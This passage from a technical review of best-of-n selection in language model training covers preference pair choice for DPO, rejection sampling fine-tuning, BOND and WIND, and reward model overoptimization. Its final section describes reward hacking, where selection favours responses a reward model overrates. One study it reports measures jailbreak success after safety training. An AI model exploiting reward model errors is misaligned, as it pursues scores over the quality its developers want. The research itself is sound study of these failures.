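| No preference training | – | 23.8% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

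Going from two responses to five brought a large gain, and the other three models also improved, by 1 to 9 points. Beyond five, none of them improved steadily. The fine-tuned Llama model's results fluctuated, and the Mistral instruct model improved slightly before declining. With 805 questions, these win rates have a standard error of one to two points, so the rise from 5 to 20 could be chance. The lower results for all three of the largest pools are less likely to be chance.

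To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven points in each pool's scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ either side of the mean. They trained each of the four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 models.

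Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five responses and 5 points higher than pairing the best and worst of 200. Pairs that were too close did badly, with a win rate of only 34.63% for $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu + \sigma$.

A repeat with 400 samples per prompt shows the effect of the rejected response most clearly. In each row the chosen response is the highest-scoring of the 400:

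| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% |

In these results, an average response works almost as well as one at the $\mu - 2\sigma$ position, which Xiao and colleagues call crucial. The results more clearly support avoiding the very worst response.

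Their practical recipe applies this lesson by taking the best of all $n$ responses as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, although with normal rewards it averages about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$. Given the table, the discrepancy probably does little harm. With this recipe, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

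The gain is modest for the amount of sampling. Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for DPO with pairs chosen from 400 samples, compared with 48.2% in an earlier group's published result for DPO with five samples. The earlier group reached 53.7% with five samples by replacing DPO with another loss, SimPO.

### Why the very worst response makes a bad example

Models trained on the most extreme pairs had the lowest training loss but did worse than models trained on less extreme ones, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Their theoretical argument starts from the reward gap between the best and worst of $n$ responses, which grows roughly like $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They put this gap into the DPO loss, $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the best and worst responses. The sigmoid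 is nearly flat when the gap is large, so the pair provides little learning signal and the model fits quirks of the outliers instead.

The argument is incomplete because the DPO loss does not include the reward model's scores. The loss depends on the policy's log-ratios, which all start at zero, so an extreme pair begins with the same loss as any other pair. Its loss falls faster only if the policy can more easily distinguish the two responses.

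The wider reward gap probably doesn't explain such a large drop either. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 scores lies at about $\mu - 2.75\sigma$. Moving the rejected response there from $\mu - 2\sigma$ widens the gap to the best response only from 4.75 to 5.5 standard deviations, yet the win rate fell from 48.1% to 43.1%. Perhaps the lowest-scoring responses are a different kind of text, such as answers that break off or repeat themselves. The policy could then lower its loss by learning to recognise broken text, which it rarely produces anyway. Xiao and colleagues don't report what these responses look like, so this is a guess.

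Reward model errors at the top of the pool are a less likely cause of the decline in results from best-versus-worst pairs as $n$ grew. The improved recipe also uses the highest-scoring response in the whole pool as the chosen one, and its results rose with $n$.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, provide more evidence that the widest reward gap is not the best target. They argue that a pair should differ in quality but in little else, and rate each pair by

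$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. Choosing the pair with the highest rating from five responses, instead of the pair with the widest reward gap, raised the length-controlled win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.8% to 24.8%. The average reward gap fell by 15%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat the change made almost no difference (22.36% to 22.41%).

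Selecting pairs by similarity alone helped only slightly. When Huang and Goyal chose the most similar pair and ignored the rewards, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 14.8%, compared with 12.6% without preference training.

They also enlarged the pool from five to eight responses for the same model. This increased the number of possible pairs from 10 to 28, but the win rate rose only from 22.41% to 23.35%. They suspect that samples from a single model are too alike for a larger pool to add much.

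### Which models fill the pool

If samples from one model are too alike, a developer could fill the pool with responses from several models. Melikidze and colleagues tested how much the mix matters by changing which of their 30 language models supplied the responses. They selected pairs for a large quality gap. Restricting the pool to the 15 largest models hurt DPO results substantially, presumably because it left few weak responses to reject. Using only the 15 smallest gave reasonably good results, and using just the five largest and five smallest was competitive with using all 30.

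A mixed pool also gives the policy more ways to distinguish chosen from rejected responses by features other than quality. In one of Huang and Goyal's datasets, the chosen response always came from Gemma-2-9B and the rejected one from Mistral-7B. Training on it lowered the raw win rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 10.4% to 9.0%. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were for emojis. Several stylistic tokens, including one for an emoji, were also much more common in the chosen responses than the rejected ones.

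This kind of shortcut can be dangerous in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts. They paired the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest from three kinds of pool: the model's own samples, responses from six models of similar size, and responses from eleven models including GPT-4o. They then measured how often 100 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, drew a fully harmful answer.

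The models trained on their own samples were the safest. Both mixed pools gave worse results, and using a stronger model's response directly as the chosen one was worse still. Scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU barely changed under any method, so those benchmarks may be insensitive to this kind of training.

Wang and colleagues attribute the safety failures to how easily the policy can distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the policy wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated the two groups by a wide margin. When the policy wrote both, the loss fell slowly. As with the most extreme pairs from Xiao and colleagues, a very low training loss was associated with a worse model.

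Developers can also change the mix of response quality in a pool without adding other models. Pukdee and colleagues over- or under-sampled responses in certain score ranges and trained reward models on 512 best-versus-random pairs from pools of four. According to their theory, the pool should contain many responses whose quality lies between the two kinds the reward model must distinguish. For safety, where those kinds are harmful and acceptable answers, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. For grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose with fewer mid-scoring responses and fell with more high-scoring ones. The policy already solved most of these problems, so its mid-scoring responses were about as good as the correct answers in the test.

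### Why reward models and DPO respond differently

Melikidze and colleagues used each of their datasets both for DPO and to train a reward model, so the two uses can be compared directly. Their judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model, measured by the average of four benchmarks for DPO and by RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| How the pair was selected | Average score, chosen / rejected | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
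|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of 30 | 4.93 / 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4.75 / 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Two at random | 4.52 / 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two that are both probably good | 4.86 / 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Always a 32-billion and a 0.6-billion Qwen model | 4.55 / 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Pairing responses from two fixed Qwen models, a method also used for Olmo 3, gave the best policy and the worst reward model in the table. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, and data from the same two models give it little variety. Random pairs have small quality gaps but cover many kinds of response. They produced a reward model nearly as good as the one from best-versus-worst pairs, but less than half the gain with DPO.

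Best-versus-worst pairs did well for DPO here, which seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, but the pool sizes may explain the difference. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of 30 responses lie at about $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ on average, the positions that worked best in Xiao and colleagues' grid. The comparison is rough, because responses from 30 different models vary much more in quality than 30 samples from one policy. Most of the DPO gain came from AlpacaEval 2 and a test of truthfulness, while the score for following precise instructions fell slightly.

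A reward model can multiply all its scores by ten without changing the order of any two responses, so the stretched scores it learns from large pools do no harm to a later best-of-n selection. In DPO, however, the score is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the policy can widen a margin only by changing the probabilities it assigns to responses.

The formula from Pukdee and colleagues shows how far it would have to move. Suppose that the pool comes from the reference model, with an independent rejected response. Setting the DPO score equal to $(n-1)\log F$ plus a constant gives

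$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \propto F^{\,(n-1)/\beta}$$

This is the best-of-n multiplier for a pool of $1 + (n-1)/\beta$ responses. With $n = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that minimises the loss is as selective as best-of-41, at a KL divergence of about 2.7 nats. Xiao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At that value, the policy that minimises the loss is as selective as best-of-401 (5.0 nats) when pairs come from pools of five, and roughly as selective as best-of-20,000 (8.9 nats) when they come from pools of 200.

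If the labels are perfectly consistent, best-versus-worst pairs from a single pool have no finite target. A short training run stops well before such extreme targets, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves. Enlarging the pool without changing $\beta$ also makes the target policy more extreme. To keep the same target, a developer would have to raise $\beta$ in proportion to $n - 1$, where $n$ is the pool size.

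## How much of the selection does a model absorb when it is trained on its best samples?

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains only on the best responses in the pool, whereas DPO trains on responses from both ends. The developer samples $n$ responses to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and runs ordinary supervised training on the kept responses. The developer can then repeat the process with the new policy. Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023) are a well-known early example, and Gui and colleagues list them among the projects that fine-tuned repeatedly on best-of-n samples. If the training worked perfectly, one sample from the new policy would be as good as the best of $n$ from the old one.

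The name "rejection sampling" comes from an older statistical method that has no fixed pool size. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes this method, which accepts each sample with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\lambda}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The accepted samples then follow the exponential tilt exactly, with $\lambda$ as the KL coefficient. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, a response with a reward of 0.5 has only a 0.7% chance of acceptance. Developers avoid this waste by keeping a fixed share of the samples, so the pool size sets the selection pressure instead of $\lambda$.

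### The best for each prompt or the best overall

The full scores from Lambert's example with five prompts show what a developer loses by keeping the best responses overall instead of the best for each prompt:

| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Best per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
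| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Selecting overall raises the average score of the kept responses only from 0.76 to 0.78, and it drops the hardest prompt, prompt 5. The dropped response scored 0.15 above its prompt's average, while its replacement scored only 0.125 above its own prompt's average. Selecting overall therefore partly selects for easy prompts. If the developer repeats the round, prompt 5 will probably be left out again, because the policy has not been trained on it.

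Selecting the best samples across all prompts is also unreliable with reward models, because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. All the scores for one prompt can therefore be higher than those for another even if the responses are no better. Selecting across prompts makes more sense when scores have a common meaning, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

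### How rounds compound

The winner of best-of-n falls below quantile $t$ of the original policy with probability $t^n$. Suppose that training copies this distribution perfectly. Each sample in the second round then falls below $t$ with probability $t^n$, and the best of $n$ such samples does so with probability

$$(t^n)^n = t^{n^2}$$

After $r$ rounds the exponent is $n^r$, so the policy matches best-of-$n^r$ from the original policy. For best-of-4:

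| Rounds | Samples per prompt so far | Equivalent pool size | KL divergence from the original policy (nats, upper bound) | Win rate against the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 3 | 12 | 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

If the model fully absorbed the selection in each round, three rounds of best-of-4 training would select as strongly as one round of best-of-64, using 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. The KL divergence from the original policy would grow faster than the number of rounds. Each round would move the policy 0.64 nats from the previous one, but three rounds would move it 3.17 nats from the original, about five times as much.

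### Why ordinary fine-tuning falls short

Real training falls far short of this. Gui and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, for dialogue and for summarization, and fine-tuned the model on the winners. The fine-tuned model was only marginally better than the original, whereas best-of-8 sampling would beat the original in 89% of comparisons. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) also found that fine-tuning on winners gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence when they trained a small model to write positive film reviews.

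The signal from selection is tiny compared with the text that contains it. On winning responses held out of training, the average loss can fall by at most the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the original policy, which is 0.64 nats per response for best-of-4. A 200-token response with an average loss of 0.5 nats per token has a total loss of 100 nats, so absorbing the selection perfectly would lower the loss by less than 1%. If the training loss falls by several nats per response, the model is mostly memorising the training responses. A developer with few prompts therefore has to choose between stopping early, with the selection only partly learned, and continuing into overfitting. For each kept response, best-of-64 gives a signal five times as large as best-of-4 but needs sixteen times as many samples.

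The model may also be unable to represent the target. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, studies this theoretically for bit-string generation. If the model can represent the target, training on good outputs handles long responses better than training a reward model and using best-of-n. If it can't, which method does better depends on how the model falls short.

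These shortfalls also compound over rounds. If each round of best-of-4 moves the policy only as far as a perfect round of best-of-2 would, three rounds reach best-of-8 instead of best-of-64, for a KL divergence of 1.20 nats instead of 3.17.

Win rates give a rough measure of how much selection a model has absorbed. Perfect best-of-$m$ wins $m/(m+1)$ of comparisons with the original policy, so a trained model that wins a share $w$ matches

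$$m = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A win rate of 75%, for example, corresponds to best-of-3. As another check, Lambert suggests training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen samples. At the start of training, random samples from the policy's own output do not systematically push the model in any direction. If the model trained on selected responses does no better than this control, the selection is not helping.

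### Adding the worst response

Gui and colleagues got much closer to best-of-8 with a method called BoNBoN, which also uses the worst response in the pool. It keeps the fine-tuning loss on the best response and adds a squared loss that sets how far training should separate the best from the worst. Under the best-of-n distribution, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the best response exceeds that for the worst by an average of

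$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

This follows from the exponential variables used earlier to derive the KL formula. The sum in brackets is the average difference between the largest and smallest of $n$ values of $-\log F$, and the best-of-n multiplier scales it by $n-1$. The target is 5.5 for $n = 4$, 18.2 for $n = 8$ and 49.8 for $n = 16$. The pool size enters the loss directly through this target, which is finite, unlike DPO's target on perfectly consistent best-versus-worst pairs.

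The squared loss depends only on the gap, so training on it alone can minimize it by making both responses less likely, and in practice the model moved towards very long responses. The fine-tuning loss on the winner prevents this. With a pool of eight, the BoNBoN model won about 85% of the time against the original in one of the dialogue comparisons, which corresponds to best-of-5.7.

### Training towards the best-of-n distribution

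Other methods use the best-of-n formula itself and differ mainly in which direction of the KL divergence they minimise. The forward divergence, which ordinary fine-tuning on winners minimises, averages over responses from best-of-n and is large if the policy would rarely produce them. The backward divergence averages over the policy's own responses and is large if best-of-n would rarely return them.

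Writing $\pi_{\text{best}}$ for the best-of-n distribution and using the multiplier $nF^{n-1}$, the backward divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{best}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F] - \log n$$

Minimising this objective is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with $\log F$ as the reward and a KL coefficient of $1/(n-1)$. A developer can therefore raise $n$ from 4 to 100 by changing the KL coefficient, without sampling larger pools.

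The developer still has to estimate $F$, usually by sampling responses from the reference model and counting how many score lower. Errors in this estimate matter more as $n$ grows. If a response's true quantile is 0.80 and the estimate is 0.85, its weight $F^{n-1}$ is overestimated by a factor of 1.2 for $n = 4$, 2.5 for $n = 16$ and 46 for $n = 64$. Errors of this size are common with 16 reference samples.

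Amini and colleagues minimise only the backward divergence, in a method they call variational best-of-n. On film reviews, half of the models with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence came from this method, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from BoNBoN and standard reinforcement learning. BoNBoN did much worse here than Gui and colleagues report, though the models and tasks were different. On summarization with $n = 100$, variational best-of-n beat standard reinforcement learning at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones. Actual best-of-100 sampling was clearly better than either.

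Estimating $F$ does not seem to require many samples. Amini and colleagues used 200 per prompt for summarization, but in a test on film reviews with $n = 10$, 32 samples gave results competitive with those from larger numbers.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) combine the two directions in *BOND*. Their loss is an average of the fine-tuning loss on best-of-n winners and a reinforcement learning loss that uses the estimated quantile as the reward. They tested it on news summaries with $n = 4$, 8 and 16, using 16 reference samples per prompt to estimate quantiles. The pattern was the same at all three sizes. The equal mix brought the policy close to best-of-n in both directions, whereas minimising one divergence left the other larger. The mix also raised the reward quantiles about as much as the backward divergence alone. The forward divergence alone raised them less, which is further evidence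 that a model absorbs less of the selection when it is trained only on winners.

### Repeating the distillation

With a fixed reference model, BOND's rewards levelled off during training, and they did so sooner with smaller pools. Sessa and colleagues then replaced the fixed reference with an anchor, which they reset to the current policy every 1,000 steps, and trained the policy to match the best of $n = 2$ or $n = 4$ samples from it. Rewards then kept rising, faster with $n = 4$ than with $n = 2$. For a given KL divergence from the original model, selecting repeatedly from small pools did about as well as selecting once from a large pool.

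J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, uses $n = 2$. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor. It fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor response and gives the policy's own response a penalty of $\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor responses. With this penalty, a median response, which loses to both a quarter of the time, has an average reward of $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$, which equals the log of its quantile. The anchor moves a little towards the policy at every step. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, these gradual updates gave the same reward as updating the anchor every 50 steps, with a significantly lower KL divergence. Google used J-BOND for several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

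With a moving anchor, "best-of-2" describes the selection in only one step. The total selection pressure depends on how fast the anchor moves and when training stops.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Faster WIND* that perfect rounds would eventually put all the probability on the responses with the highest score, in the same proportions as in the reference model. If only one response has the highest score, the policy ends up giving it every time. If three responses tie for the top score, with original probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, they end up with 17%, 33% and 50%. The limit is the same for every pool size of two or more, so $n$ affects only how quickly the policy gets there.

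A developer can prevent this by mixing some of the reference model back in after each round. With the mixing rates that Yang and colleagues use, the limit satisfies

$$\pi_\infty(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, W(y)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $W(y)$ is the probability that $y$ scores at least as high as a sample from the limiting policy itself. Here too the pool size drops out, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back.

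The effect of mixing in the reference model can differ sharply between prompts, and on hard prompts it can cancel most of the selection. Suppose that responses are either good or bad and $\lambda = 0.5$. If half of the reference model's responses are good, the bad ones disappear in the limit. If only 10% are good, the formula gives a limit of 13% good responses.

WIND, a method proposed by Yang and colleagues, avoids the repeated best-of-n step. It draws two responses per prompt, compares them, and trains towards a policy that, apart from the effect of a KL penalty, no other policy beats more than half the time. When the KL penalty is small, this policy is close to the limit of repeated best-of-n.

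They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations with WIND and with their own variant of J-BOND. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by GPT-4, WIND's average rose from 7.99 to 8.06 and then 8.20, while the J-BOND variant's fell from 7.86 to 7.85 and then 7.78. These differences are small and could partly be chance, but the J-BOND results give no sign that further rounds of selection improved the answers.

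### Tasks with checkable answers

BOND and the other methods above rely on scores that rank every response. With a pass/fail check, such as one for mathematics answers, selection can only remove the failures. If a developer keeps one correct answer per prompt at random and drops prompts that have none, a larger pool only makes it more likely that a hard prompt gets a training example at all:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Prompts kept, $n = 8$ | $n = 32$ | $n = 64$ |
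|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 47% |

Keeping every correct answer has the same drawback as selecting the best scores overall, which is that easy prompts contribute more examples than hard ones. With 64 samples per prompt, a prompt that the policy solves half the time supplies about 32 examples, while one that it solves 1% of the time supplies fewer than one on average.

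The best-known experiment on pool size comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled between 1 and 100 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. From the correct solutions, they kept one for each distinct list of equations, added these to the human-written solutions, and trained the base model on the combined set. Three samples per question raised accuracy by about two points, and each further doubling tended to add less. The results for 100 samples were:

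| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy with sampled solutions | Correct samples per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

Every question already had a human solution, so the larger pools added variety but no new questions. For the 7B model, going from 12 samples to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions per question only from 2.2 to 5.25. Keeping duplicate correct solutions in the training data gave similar accuracy but made training take much longer. The 33B model produced the most correct samples but gained nothing, probably because it had nearly memorised the training questions and kept writing the same solutions. Combining samples from several models gave about 13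 distinct solutions per question and raised the 7B model's accuracy to 49.3%, though this also used at least four times as many samples.

A more recent comparison found even less benefit from large pools. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teacher model made 8, 32 or 64 attempts at each question, and smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on one correct answer per question. Eight attempts improved average accuracy by about 1%, and 32 or 64 gave slightly worse results. One possible explanation is that with more attempts, the teacher gets more questions right by luck. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 1% of the time, about 8% of the questions the teacher can't solve with sound reasoning will supply a training example after 8 attempts, and about 47% will after 64.

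If the pool is too small, most prompts may yield no training example. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts in a recommendation task and kept the first acceptable response to each prompt. Only 32% of the prompts yielded an example, and no versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples did better on development data than the model they started from.

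Developers can use a graded score instead of pass/fail even when the correct answer is known. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) scores each piece of reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct item, then keeps the best one for each prompt if its score is above zero. A larger pool yields examples for more prompts and raises the scores of the examples kept. The threshold also prevents training on the best of a bad pool, which plain best-of-n selection would allow.

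The gain from training on the best samples also depends on the starting model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested rejection sampling fine-tuning followed by DPO. Leaving out the rejection sampling stage lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 42.8% to 37.1%, but it lowered a 27-billion-parameter model's score only from 79.6% to 78.8%. As with LLaMA 33B, the stronger model gained little from its own correct answers.

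Small differences between pool sizes are reliable only if repeated runs confirm them. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model trained on all of its own correct solutions scored 60.1% on easy and medium problems in one run and 55.7% in another with a different random seed. On hard problems, results varied by 4 to 8 points between runs, which is more than most of the pool-size effects above.

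## When does a larger pool pick the reward model's mistakes?

Training on the best of a pool helps only if the highest-scoring response is good. A reward model's score is a response's true quality plus some error, so a response can win because it is good or because the model overrates it. Larger pools contain better responses, but they also contain more responses that the reward model badly overrates. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. If selection goes far enough, true quality can stall or fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

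### Ordinary errors and rare huge ones

Suppose first that quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average quality of responses with score $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu_q + (s - \mu_s)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where $\mu_q$ and $\mu_s$ are the average quality and the average score. With equal variances the fraction is one half. A winner that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, 1.5 points better and overrated by 1.5 points. The fraction doesn't depend on the score, so half of the expected score gain is real at every pool size. The scores promise too much, but a larger pool still gives better responses.

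Now take a second reward model that scores 999 responses in a thousand exactly right. The remaining one gets an undeserved bonus, perhaps for a phrase that the reward model overrates. The bonuses vary widely and outweigh any difference in quality. If the pool contains no overrated response, which has probability $0.999^n$, the best response wins. Otherwise an overrated one wins, and its quality is only average. The table gives average gains in standard deviations of quality:

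| Pool size | Normal error: score gain | Normal error: quality gain | Rare huge errors: quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 5.20 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

With 5,000 responses, the score of the second model's winner is almost entirely error. Yet this model picks the better of two random responses 99.9% of the time, compared with only 75% for the first model. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in a very large pool.

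The second model is a crude version of heavy-tailed error, where the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a similar kind of selection, which keeps every response above a score threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed enough and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the kept responses falls back to the policy's ordinary average, because a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality and a large error together. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality grows without limit, because a very high score usually needs both.

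Kwa and colleagues also checked real reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But a sample of that size could easily miss a fault that affects one response in 100,000. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and that model would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, so best-of-n would never find it.

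A large pool can still be unsafe when the error has light tails, because the theorem also assumes that error is independent of quality. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of how this assumption can fail. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selecting for high scores will then favour answers that are far too long.

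### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure overoptimization without paying for a huge number of human labels, so they used a reward model as the labeller. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and they defined its score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

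For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL comes from the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors eat into it. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using pools of up to 1,000 and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

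The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Because KL grows so slowly with $n$, a small change in $\beta$ changes the best pool size a lot. With $\alpha = 1$, the peak is at about $n = 1{,}400$ when $\beta = 0.2$ and about $n = 150$ when $\beta = 0.25$. The curve is flat near its top, so a developer who used 1,400 responses when 150 was best would lose only 6% of the gain, but would sample more than nine times as many responses.

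Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data made no difference.

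Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its responses were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The design measures the proxy's errors against the gold model, whose scores are correct by definition. It therefore leaves out errors in human judgment, since people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. In practice, overoptimization could start earlier than these curves suggest.

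### What later experiments changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and looked for the data trend that Gao and colleagues couldn't determine. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the best pool size up to 8,192 and recorded the gold gain there. This peak gain grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, although a line in $\log M$ explained almost as much (99.0%).

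Either way, the benefit grows very slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The trend held when added noise flipped a third of the labels.

Their theory also suggests how far to select. In their model, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further selection gains nothing. For best-of-n, this means that the useful pool size grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

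This is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows $p$. The model also treats each response's quality as independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, and Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on new prompts. The proxy in their proof makes the best possible use of the data, so its gains level off but never fall, and the theory therefore explains the limit on the gain better than it explains the decline.

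In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, and saw true reward rise and then fall in only some runs. They propose finding the peak by measuring true quality on a sample of responses, perhaps with a stronger and more expensive judge, and solving for the $n$ at which the gain stops growing. The same calibration can set the temperature in soft best-of-$n$. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, a tuned temperature gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ from about $n = 50$.

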